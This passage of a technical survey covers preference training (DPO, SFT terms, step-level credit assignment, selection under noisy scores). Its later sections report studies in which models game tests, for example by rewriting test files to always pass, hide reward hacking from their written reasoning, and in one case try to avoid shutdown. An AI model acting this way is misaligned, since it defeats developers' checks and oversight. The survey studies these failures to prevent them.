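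This objection holds for single-token responses, but it does not show that squeezing is harmless in longer text. Once two long responses diverge, the upward and downward pushes act on different hidden states, so they may not cancel as neatly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same fixed setting and defends it by arguing that several effects seen there also appear when developers fine-tune real language models.

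*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. DPO's automatic weight is meant to fade until training ignores these pairs, but it fades slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, the weight drops only from 0.5 to 0.27 after the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown 22,000-fold. On this view, the remedy is to keep preference optimisation but limit the push on responses that are already unlikely.

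Removing the downward push altogether might weaken generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's update into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. Lowering rejected responses had no clear effect on the final result for data like the training set, but it did have one for unfamiliar data, later in training. The paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

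### Holding up the chosen response

The most common remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − λ · E[log π(y_c|x)]

λ sets the strength of the added SFT term, which directly opposes any fall in the chosen response's probability. Its gradient is weak while that response is still likely. In the "No" over "Never" example, with equal coefficients and no automatic weight, the SFT term's initial push on the hidden state is about 4% as large as the pair's. After one pair step, when "No" has fallen from 0.85 to 0.68, the SFT term's push is about half as large as the pair's. The term therefore does more to counter displacement once it has begun than to prevent it.

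In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering by CHES raised the rate more. An SFT term also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which may be only the better of two poor ones.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty inside DPO's loss:

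L = −E[ log σ( m − βλ · max(0, log π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_c|x)) ) ]

As before, m is the chosen response's implicit score minus the rejected one's. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 30. Then m is 2.8 and DPO's loss is 0.06, so the pair looks almost solved. With λ = 10, DPO-Positive's penalty reduces 2.8 to 0.8 and the loss becomes 0.37, so training keeps pushing the chosen response's probability back up. Unlike the SFT term, which pushes weakly from the start, the penalty has no effect until the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Razin and colleagues did not include DPO-Positive in their refusal experiment, so it gives no direct comparison between DPO-Positive and filtering.

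Both remedies control the probability of only one response. If the chosen response keeps its probability while the rejected one loses some, the other responses must together gain exactly what the rejected one lost.

### A model that kept its chosen responses but lost a skill

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) shows how training with the SFT remedy can affect other tasks. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with β = 0.5 and an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. In 378 pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the rejected response called the wrong software tool. Yuan fixed the analysis plan in advance and repeated the run with eight random seeds.

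The chosen responses ended about as likely as they started, and at least 96% of the growth in m came from pushing rejected responses down. The final m of about 7 corresponds to a gap of 14 in log-probability per token, so on average each token of a rejected response became about 1.2 million times less likely. Yuan measured this on the compressed, 4-bit version of the model used in training. On the uncompressed model, m was about 3, which still means a factor of roughly 400 per token. The chosen responses also dipped there before recovering, as one would expect from a term that reacts to a fall.

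Yuan then measured three skills, with 160 questions for each.

| Task | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company's ticker, a section and a date | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured tool call | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | −30 | −1.47 |

Extraction held up, tool calls got slightly worse and categorisation collapsed. None of the training pairs involved categorisation, so a developer who tested only the trained skills would have missed the damage. Yuan suggests that categorisation declined most because its answers are short labels, the outputs least like the long analyses that training favoured. Three tasks are too few to test this explanation. Extraction may also have held up partly because many of its questions concerned filings that appeared in the training pairs.

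The study cannot show that negative gradients caused the damage, because Yuan did not run a version without the SFT term, and that term also trained the model towards long responses. It does show that a model's other abilities can get worse during training even when the probability of the chosen responses stays steady.

Measurement errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% under exact string matching, mostly because the model had changed how it wrote section numbers, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan counted both forms as correct, accuracy was 98.8%.

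Most of the drop in categorisation occurred while m was between 1 and 3. A squared loss like IPO's, applied to the same per-token log-ratios, would be lowest at m = 0.5, so training might stop before m reached that range. Yuan did not try this, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too, so limiting m may not be enough on its own.

### Choosing different pairs

Dropping near-identical pairs addresses the cause of displacement more directly, and it produced the best result in the refusal experiment. However, the filter that worked discarded at least 85% of the pairs. Filtering may also remove useful pairs, such as two solutions that differ by one algebra mistake. Pairs are valuable partly because they can isolate an error like this, but the pairs that do so may be among the most similar in the dataset. Yet displacement also does the most harm on reasoning problems. Few responses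 are correct, so almost any probability that leaves the chosen response goes to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES would improve general instruction-following.

Another option is to keep similar pairs but change how much the rejected response counts. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of two good responses that score 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO treats the second only as the rejected response and can lower the probability of both to widen the gap between them. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses the scores to reweight the rejected response, and it improved results on three common tests of chat models. Like NVIDIA's reward-aware loss, it uses the scores to avoid unlearning good responses. It would not detect a pair whose scores differ widely but whose hidden states are similar.

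On-policy sampling helps reduce squeezing because a model mostly samples responses that are already likely. Pushing down a rejected response then tends to lower the probability of the most likely response instead of raising it. But on-policy sampling does not prevent displacement. The refusal pairs were on-policy, and they caused displacement because a model that usually refuses tends to produce two refusals for the same prompt. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled responses from a varied set of models, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall.

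However, Razin and colleagues sampled only once, before training began. If they had sampled again as the models started to comply, the new pairs would have included more harmful responses, which the judge would have marked as worse than refusals. Repeated sampling should therefore correct some displacement after it appears, but is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Ren describes a related effect in GRPO, "lazy likelihood displacement", and reports better average results on mathematics from not penalising some tokens in wrong answers.

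Training pressure can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model wrote about reward hacking less often but showed more signs of doing it, and the share of hacks it left unmentioned more than tripled.

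## Which bad outputs are worth learning from

Some negative examples make a model worse, and others teach it very little. How much it learns from one depends largely on whether the penalty falls on the part of the response that was wrong.

A wrong solution to a maths problem usually contains many correct steps, and a right one can contain mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. A label on the whole response doesn't distinguish between them, so DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps in a rejected solution along with the mistake, and filtered fine-tuning reinforces the mistakes in any solution that passes. Working out which steps were responsible for a result is called *credit assignment*. The DPO gradient cancels over opening lines that two solutions share, but independently sampled solutions usually diverge within a few words. After that, if the same calculation appears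 in both, DPO makes it more likely in the context of the chosen solution and less likely in the context of the rejected one.

### Cutting wrong answers short

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this problem. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, with worked solutions, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on increasing amounts of this data. With plain SFT, the error rate fell in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

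Filtered fine-tuning did better. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, kept up to four different correct ones and trained the base model on those. This worked as well as SFT on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Even with only one solution per problem, training on self-generated solutions beat training on the stronger models' solutions by more than a percentage point. The self-generated solutions were more probable under the base model, so they suggest that the model could fit them with less memorising.

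Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping. As the number of solutions rose from 10,000 to 50,000, the error rate levelled off, and on GSM8K it rose. The verifier checked only final answers, so it passed solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps. In one problem, a girl has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet and receives $45 in gifts. The model's solution falsely stated that she needed 100 × 2 = $200, but it did not use that figure and correctly concluded that she was $5 short.

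To test whether such *spurious steps* do harm, Setlur and colleagues took correct solutions and inserted extra steps from which the model usually went on to fail. Every solution still ended in the right answer, but training the SFT model on these solutions made it worse.

When standard DPO was trained on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions, results stayed roughly flat as the number of problems grew. The researchers then cut each wrong solution off at the step from which the model could no longer recover. DPO then kept improving as the data grew, and it matched SFT trained on eight times as many problems.

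Because errors fall slowly as data grow, the factor of eight corresponds to only about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH, by the fitted curves. Filtered fine-tuning had already achieved a factor of two without negative examples. The factor of eight also refers only to the number of problems and excludes the compute needed to sample completions from every step of eight wrong solutions per problem.

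### Finding the first pit

*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the cutting procedure and calls the unrecoverable step the *first pit*. Suppose a problem says that Mia buys three pens at £2 each with a £20 note, then spends half her change on lunch, and asks how much she has left. The correct answer is £7, but the model answers £13. To find the pit, the program has the model finish the solution four times from each step and counts how many attempts reach £7.

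| Last step written | Completions that succeed | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the problem | 3 of 4 | |
| The pens cost 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| The change is 20 + 6 = 26 | 0 of 4 | −0.75 |
| Half of 26 is 13 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| She has £13 left | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The second step is the pit, the first step from which every completion fails. The later steps are sound reasoning from a wrong number, and Hwang and colleagues argue that penalising them could make the model less coherent. In their preference pair, the prompt is the problem plus the first step, the rejected text is the pit alone, and the chosen text is a complete correct continuation.

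They tested each part of this design on DeepSeek-Math-7B.

| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Correct continuation | Pit only | 78.5 | 37.7 |
| Next correct step only | Pit only | 75.7 | 35.8 |
| Correct continuation | Pit and all later steps | 75.9 | 36.8 |

Penalising the later steps as well lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points. Shortening the chosen text to one step lowered it by 2.7, so the gain depends as much on having a full good example as on placing the penalty precisely.

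Setlur and colleagues used a rougher version that pairs a complete correct solution with the wrong solution up to and including the pit. In Mia's case, training would still penalise the correct first step, but not the two steps after the mistake.

### The link to weighted training

The last column of the first table gives each step's *advantage*, here the change in the chance of success when the model adds that step. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable pairs of steps has the same optimum as fine-tuning with each step weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage.

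The proof reuses the formula for the target distribution. The problem plus the steps so far takes the place of the prompt, the next step takes the place of the response, and the advantage takes the place of the score:

π*(step | steps so far) ∝ π_ref(step | steps so far) · exp(A/β)

DPO reaches this target if the two candidate steps come from the reference model and the better one is preferred as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their advantages. Weighted fine-tuning on samples from the reference model also reaches it, as it does for whole responses.

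Suppose that after the first step, the model correctly subtracts 75% of the time and wrongly adds 25% of the time, and that subtracting always leads to the right answer. The advantages are then +0.25 and −0.75. At β = 0.5 the weights are 1.65 and 0.22, and the target raises the correct step's probability from 75% to 96%.

Both weights are positive, so in principle a model can learn from wrong solutions without any negative gradient, although those solutions are still needed to find where the chance of success drops. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because the program always marks the pit as rejected, and DPO has no finite optimum for pairs that always have the same winner.

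The same analysis suggests correct solutions can also supply negative examples. In an experiment on MATH, Setlur and colleagues also cut correct solutions at the first step with a low success rate and used the fragments as rejected responses. Test error fell further at every dataset size. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar equivalence and reports gains of 1 to 7 points over plain DPO.

Other methods differ mainly in how they find the faulty step. Step-DPO relies on people or a strong model such as GPT-4 to locate the first error, then contrasts a correct next step with an incorrect one. *CPL* (2024) argues that looking only for first errors explores too few lines of reasoning, so it uses differences in advantage between steps instead.

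In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) keep every step and weight it by a score from a *process reward model*, which rates individual steps. High-scoring steps count for more in the chosen solution, and low-scoring steps in the rejected one. To train this model without judging each step separately, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step right or wrong according to its solution's final answer. Many steps are mislabelled this way, but a step that appears in both right and wrong solutions should get a middling score. The method beat DPO and Step-DPO on four base models.

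### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared how much a model learns from plausible and absurd mistakes. They used ordinary SFT to train two copies of Mistral-7B on school science questions from the ARC benchmark, one to give right answers and the other to give wrong ones. To answer a test question, the combined system subtracts the wrong-answer copy's log-probability for each option from the right-answer copy's and picks the option with the highest result. With this design, they could vary the number of right and wrong examples separately.

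The untrained model scored 60%, and training it on all 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%. Combining that copy with a second one trained on as many wrong answers raised the score to 81%. Most of the gain came early, as going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Each doubling of the right answers added less than one point on average. Using the untrained model in place of the copy trained on right answers gave similar results, so the system hardly needed right answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers cannot teach much science and must help the system use knowledge the model already has.

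Plausible mistakes worked best: accuracy reached 81% with wrong options to the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. Wrong answers to other science questions helped less. Even unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano" brought accuracy to about 70%, still above training on right answers alone. The copy trained only on right answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, so there was more to gain from training against those than against the other kinds.

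These results may not carry over to text generation, because the system can only choose between given options. The wrong-answer copy may also have learned the typical phrasing of wrong options. That could help explain the rise from 83% to 96% on HellaSwag, a test whose wrong options came from a language model. It cannot explain the benefit of the unrelated phrases, which came from a different test.

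For DPO, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* offers a theoretical reason to expect near misses to matter more. Let p_c(y|x) and p_r(y|x) be how often a response appears among the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises DPO's loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p_c(y|x)/p_r(y|x))^(1/β)

Rejected responses affect the result most when they are of a kind that is also common among the chosen responses. With β = 1, if a kind of response makes up only 0.1% of the chosen responses, training multiplies its probability by about 0.003 when it makes up 30% of the rejected responses and by about 0.002 when it makes up 60%, so it nearly vanishes either way. If it makes up 20% of the chosen responses, its probability doubles when it makes up 10% of the rejected ones and halves when it makes up 40%.

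Some developers deliberately find or create near misses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Hard Negative DPO, which uses a small verifier to find almost-correct reasoning and gives more weight to pairs that contain it. Step-Controlled DPO, covered in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), creates mistakes at chosen steps. But pairs whose two responses are too similar can cause displacement.

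### Weighting single tokens

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, apply credit assignment to individual tokens, a finer division than the spans in Span-KTO. For each token of a rejected response, they compute the gradient that would make it more likely. They take its inner product with the gradient for the paired chosen response and with the average gradient for all chosen responses, and keep the larger result, s. A large positive s means that penalising the token would also push down good text, so the token gets a smaller weight:

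w = σ(−s / s_max)

where s_max is the largest absolute value of s in that response. The weights run from 0.27 to 0.73, whereas DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

The comparison of GAW-PO with DPO used Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter SFT model as the starting point, with about 209,000 training pairs and results averaged over three runs. Across 11 benchmarks, the starting model averaged 39.86, DPO 41.02 and GAW-PO 41.99. GAW-PO had the best result of the methods tested on eight benchmarks, but most of its 0.97-point lead over DPO came from two of them, a set of reasoning tasks and a coding test. On the difficult science questions in GPQA, GAW-PO scored 29.8, below DPO's 33.3 and the starting model's 31.5.

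The scores above were at β = 0.1, and the difference was much larger at lower values of β, which weaken the pull towards the reference model. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost nearly all its ability by 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.8. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse than gradient-based ones, so smaller penalties alone do not explain the gain. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but developers can reuse them.

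### When the penalty matters during training

The value of a negative example may also depend on when the model sees it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found that late in DPO training, lowering the probability of rejected responses moved the model toward its final answers to unfamiliar prompts, while raising the probability of chosen responses moved it away from them. Early in training, the two effects were reversed.

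They interpret the early opposition as *regularisation*, which keeps the model from fitting the chosen responses too closely. In support of this, win rates on AlpacaEval fell when they left out the rejected half early in training, and also when they left out the chosen half later.

Their own improved method complicates this explanation. It starts with only the chosen half, at double strength, and gradually shifts to only the rejected half. On Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule left out the rejected half for the first 100 steps. Those steps cover most of the period in which removing it had lowered win rates. The method still beat DPO, and other schedules they tried scored 84% to 88%, compared with 72% for DPO. Early penalties therefore seem unnecessary if the model gets them later. The win rates were not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

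### Negatives that teach little or do harm

Pairing correct and wrong answers at random wastes much of the information in the wrong ones. Setlur and colleagues found that standard DPO improved the model's chance of success only at irrelevant steps. Tuning β reduced the damage but did not remove it. Pairing each correct solution with the wrong one that differed most from it helped somewhat, though less than cutting at the pit. Very different solutions are less likely to cause displacement, which may explain why they helped even though near misses are also valuable, especially when the training method can isolate the mistake.

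Mislabelled steps are harder to avoid. If a model would succeed 30% of the time from a sound step, four completions will all fail 24% of the time, and the program will mark the step as a pit. Hwang and colleagues found that using up to 32 completions did not improve results, so this kind of error may do limited harm. It is more of a concern on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, four completions from a correct first step will probably all fail, and training will penalise that step. Hwang and colleagues suspect that such weak exploration is one reason their gains were smaller on MATH than on GSM8K.

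The opposite mistake, giving a spurious step a high value, can reinforce itself. This happens when a model often reaches the right answer on training problems despite the step, because training then makes the step more common. Setlur and colleagues showed a related failure on a toy path-finding task. After too much SFT, the model had memorised its training problems and succeeded from almost every step, so its success rate no longer revealed which steps were mistakes. DPO on its errors then did no better than more SFT. The same method sharply reduced test error when it started from a less-trained copy.

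A model learns little from bad outputs it would never produce, since avoiding them does not change what it writes. Lowering their probability can still shift probability towards whatever is already most likely. Useful negatives also go out of date as the model stops making the mistakes they contain. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) addresses this by sampling new step-level pairs from the current policy in every iteration.

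## What goes wrong when only the highest-scoring outputs are reinforced

Scores contain errors, so some outputs rank highest partly through luck or a flaw in the scorer. Filtered fine-tuning reinforces these outputs as if they were the best, which can teach the model to exploit the scorer's flaws. Repeated selection can also reduce the variety of the model's answers, even when every selected output is good.

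### Selection picks up errors in the score

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring 10% of responses have an average score of 1.755 × √2 = 2.48. Their average quality is only 1.24, because quality and error vary equally and each contributes half of the average score. For the top 1%, the average score is 3.77 and the average quality is 1.88.

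If σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error, the general rule is

**average quality = average score × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)**

The table applies this to the top 1% of responses when σ_Q is 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 5.96 | 1.19 |

The responses selected by the noisiest scorer have the highest scores but the lowest quality, so a developer who watches only the scores will overestimate progress. A stricter cut-off still raises quality, but more slowly than it raises the score. Better scoring can help as much. Averaging four judges with independent errors would halve the error's standard deviation and raise the top 1%'s quality from 1.88 to 2.38, without discarding more data. Errors that the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, would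 not average out.

### When a few errors are very large

The outcome is worse if a few responses have very large scoring errors. For example, one response in a thousand might exploit a flaw that adds 10 to its score, even though it is otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Responses kept | Average score | Average quality | Share that exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.56 | 1.23 | 1% |
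| Top 1% | 4.43 | 1.72 | 10% |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.02 | over 99% |

Tightening the cut-off from 10% to 1% improves quality, but tightening it to 0.1% removes almost all the benefit of selection. Without the flaw, the top 0.1% would have an average quality of 2.38.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If such errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If the errors instead have a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without limit.

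Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose a policy produces responses with scoring errors above some large value t with probability 1/t, which adds about 1 or more to its average score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that the reference model produces such responses with probability 1/t², the KL divergence is 0.036 at t = 100 and 0.0008 at t = 10,000. The policy can therefore get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by producing rarer responses with larger errors. If the reference probability is e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence is 0.94 at t = 100 and stays close to 1 as t grows.

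The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not show this problem clearly. The researchers used a small reward model and Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling alone to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found only small gains, on text the Llama model would almost never write. These results suggest that the errors have thin tails, but the researchers could not measure the errors themselves. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, which their results on selection assume.

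A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 cannot make arbitrarily large errors, but it can pass a wrong answer. Raising the threshold won't remove that answer, because it has the same score as a correct one. If 20% of a model's answers are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the verifier, about 5% of the filtered data will be wrong.

### A limit on the harm from selection

Keeping a moderate share of outputs limits how much harm selection can do. *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2015) describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected score. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the limit is 10 times when choosing from the top 10% and 100 times when choosing from the top 1%.

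The proof takes one line. Let h(y) be the harm done by response y, which is never negative. Selection multiplies the probability of every response it keeps by 1/q, so

E_selected[h] = (1/q) · Σ_kept π(y)·h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_all π(y)·h(y) = E_π[h]/q

Filtered fine-tuning with a quantile cut-off produces the same distribution if the model fits the kept data exactly. In the example above, exploits start at 0.1% of responses, so they can make up at most 1% of the top 10% and at most 10% of the top 1%. The table shows exploits reaching both limits because nearly all of them score highly enough to be selected. These limits do not depend on the size of the error, so they also hold for heavy-tailed errors.

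Best-of-n selection has a similar limit. It can choose a response only if that response appears among the n samples, so it multiplies the response's probability by at most n. With 16 samples, exploits could rise from 0.1% of responses to at most 1.6% in one round. But the limits multiply when each round samples from the latest model. After ten rounds, the limit is a factor of 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, which is too large to give useful protection.

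The bound also depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives an intuition for when ordinary behaviour is a safe base. People who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. A language model, however, may often make mistakes that its developers did not anticipate. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A real model also generalises from the selected outputs to new prompts, where the bound gives no guarantee.

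### How filtered data can teach reward hacking

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) describes an early experiment on this kind of generalisation. It used expert iteration (repeated best-of-n fine-tuning) to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of tasks that rewarded bad behaviour such as sycophancy. In each of 15 rounds, the model generated five responses to every prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. Reward hacking became 2.6 times as common on four other sets of tasks.

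The rise in hacking ranged from 1 percentage point, on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, on a task where the model could choose code written only to pass the tests. The model also reasoned more often about how its answer would be judged, although only the answer was scored. All the training prompts rewarded hacking, so the experiment shows that selection can spread it but not how often this happens in ordinary training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that expert iteration made GPT-4o-mini more prone to gaming its tasks when the model could also reflect on earlier attempts.

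Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied cheating solutions that got into the training data by accident. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 solutions to puzzles in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The model had to write its solution in one file, but it could also change the file that tested the solution. As is common practice, the researchers kept every solution that passed, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by making the test always return "True".

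The researchers used this filtered data to fine-tune models that had not learned to hack in an earlier test with reinforcement learning alone. The fine-tuned models hacked very little at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was hacking on over 96% of problems by the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. A low rate of hacking after filtered fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to train further against the same flawed tests.

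The share of hacks in the training data also mattered. Every run used 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences between runs. With 5% hacks, all three small models tested began hacking later, and the hacking rate levelled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45–52% at the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares.

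The hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests the model could see, the hacking rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. The method also changed, from rewriting the test to copying expected answers into the code.

The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO, which penalises below-average outputs, but this did not prevent hacking because successful hacks received high scores. DPO would have the same problem, since any pair built from those scores would label a successful hack as the better response. Negative examples only teach a model to avoid the kinds of outputs that received low scores.

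Learning to hack can also affect behaviour outside the trained tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,073 harmless examples of hacking, such as low-quality writing that satisfied a simple scoring rule. In a separate test, the model tried to hack 94% of chess games. It also gave harmful advice and sometimes tried to avoid being shut down. These effects appeared even when the researchers mixed in a lot of ordinary data, but training on only the coding examples did not cause the broader misbehaviour. The dataset also consisted of deliberate hacks, not ones that had slipped through a filter.

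### When the filter checks only the answer

A filter that removes every hacked answer can still leave reasoning that encourages hacking. Researchers tested this in 2025 with coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass all the tests, even if it had to special-case the incorrect one, and it did so in 28% of responses. They sampled ten responses per problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked the final set with a judge model and by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

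The model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, even though it had trained only on honest solutions. Fine-tuning it on the same solutions with the instruction kept in the prompt reduced hacking. A likely reason is that the solutions' reasoning still reflected the missing instruction. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training therefore reinforced attention to the tests, even though the solutions were honest.

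The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. In every model, however, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The final dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers did not test training on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. They also did not think this effect explains hacking in leading models. Still, the result is a warning for developers who generate data with a special prompt and then remove that prompt for training.

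### Discarding hacks or penalising them

When a detector flags a hack, a developer can discard the output or give it a low score. Discarding works well when the detector is reliable and the data are fixed. Khalifa and colleagues removed all the hacks from their filtered data and repeated both training stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition. Penalties during reinforcement learning also kept hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve.

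*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports a similar benefit with an imperfect detector. Removing suspected hacks from the correct-looking responses before fine-tuning on the rest reduced hacking and recovered much of the model's true accuracy, though less than clean data would have.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) introduced a benchmark that compares remedies for reward hacking, using Qwen3-4B in a coding environment and a medical one. An early version, with only the coding environment, most directly shows the trade-off between discarding hacked responses and penalising them. The model could replace the function that tested its code, and without any remedy it hacked in 79% of responses after training. With a perfect detector, penalising hacks reduced this to about zero and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. Both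 remedies led to slightly better coding than training in an environment without the flaw.

With weaker detectors, discarding flagged responses failed more often than penalising them. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded and one of the runs that penalised. But at the same detector accuracy, coding results were about 2.3 points better on average with discarding. When a detector flags an honest solution by mistake, discarding it only loses an example, while penalising it trains the model away from good code. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were few runs and their results varied widely.

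Discarding hacked outputs leaves some hacking behind because training does not directly penalise it. Many correct solutions also tried unnecessarily to replace the test function. The detector did not count these solutions as hacks, so the runs that discarded hacks kept reinforcing the attempts.

A penalty can also fail if it is too small. In this benchmark, an honest failure in the right format scored 0.5, and a successful hack scored 3.5 if the detector missed it or 0.5 if the detector caught it. With a detector that catches 90% of hacks, the average hack scores

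0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking therefore still scores higher on average than failing honestly, so training can reinforce hacking on problems the model cannot solve. The penalty is 3, and it would have to exceed 3.33 to bring the average below 0.5.

A larger penalty doesn't help if the detector always misses one kind of hack. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on a version of the Countdown-Code puzzles with a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of hack. Penalties eliminated the detectable kind, but the model switched to another and used it in about 26% of responses. A developer relying on this detector would have concluded that the model had stopped hacking.

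Their alternative keeps the flagged responses and their scores, but lets those responses update only added parameters that the developers delete after training. Deleting these parameters cut hacking of all kinds to nearly zero. In an environment where hacking was impossible, the share of problems the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

### How repeated selection narrows a policy

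Fitting the filtered data exactly multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. In the four-answer example with a cut-off of 0.6, C and D pass, and C remains three times as likely as D. Further rounds of the same filter don't change either probability.

Small steps on fresh samples behave differently. Let J be the pass rate, and let r be 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. If each answer has its own logit, the average change in an answer's logit is proportional to

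π(y) · (r(y) − J)

At the start, J is 0.2, so C's logit rises by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and D's by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. C gains more because it is sampled more often, and this larger gain makes it even more common in the next batch. The table shows this process in very small steps.

| | C | D | Ratio of C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Exact fit to filtered data | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
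| Small steps, 50% pass | 0.43 | 0.07 | 6 |
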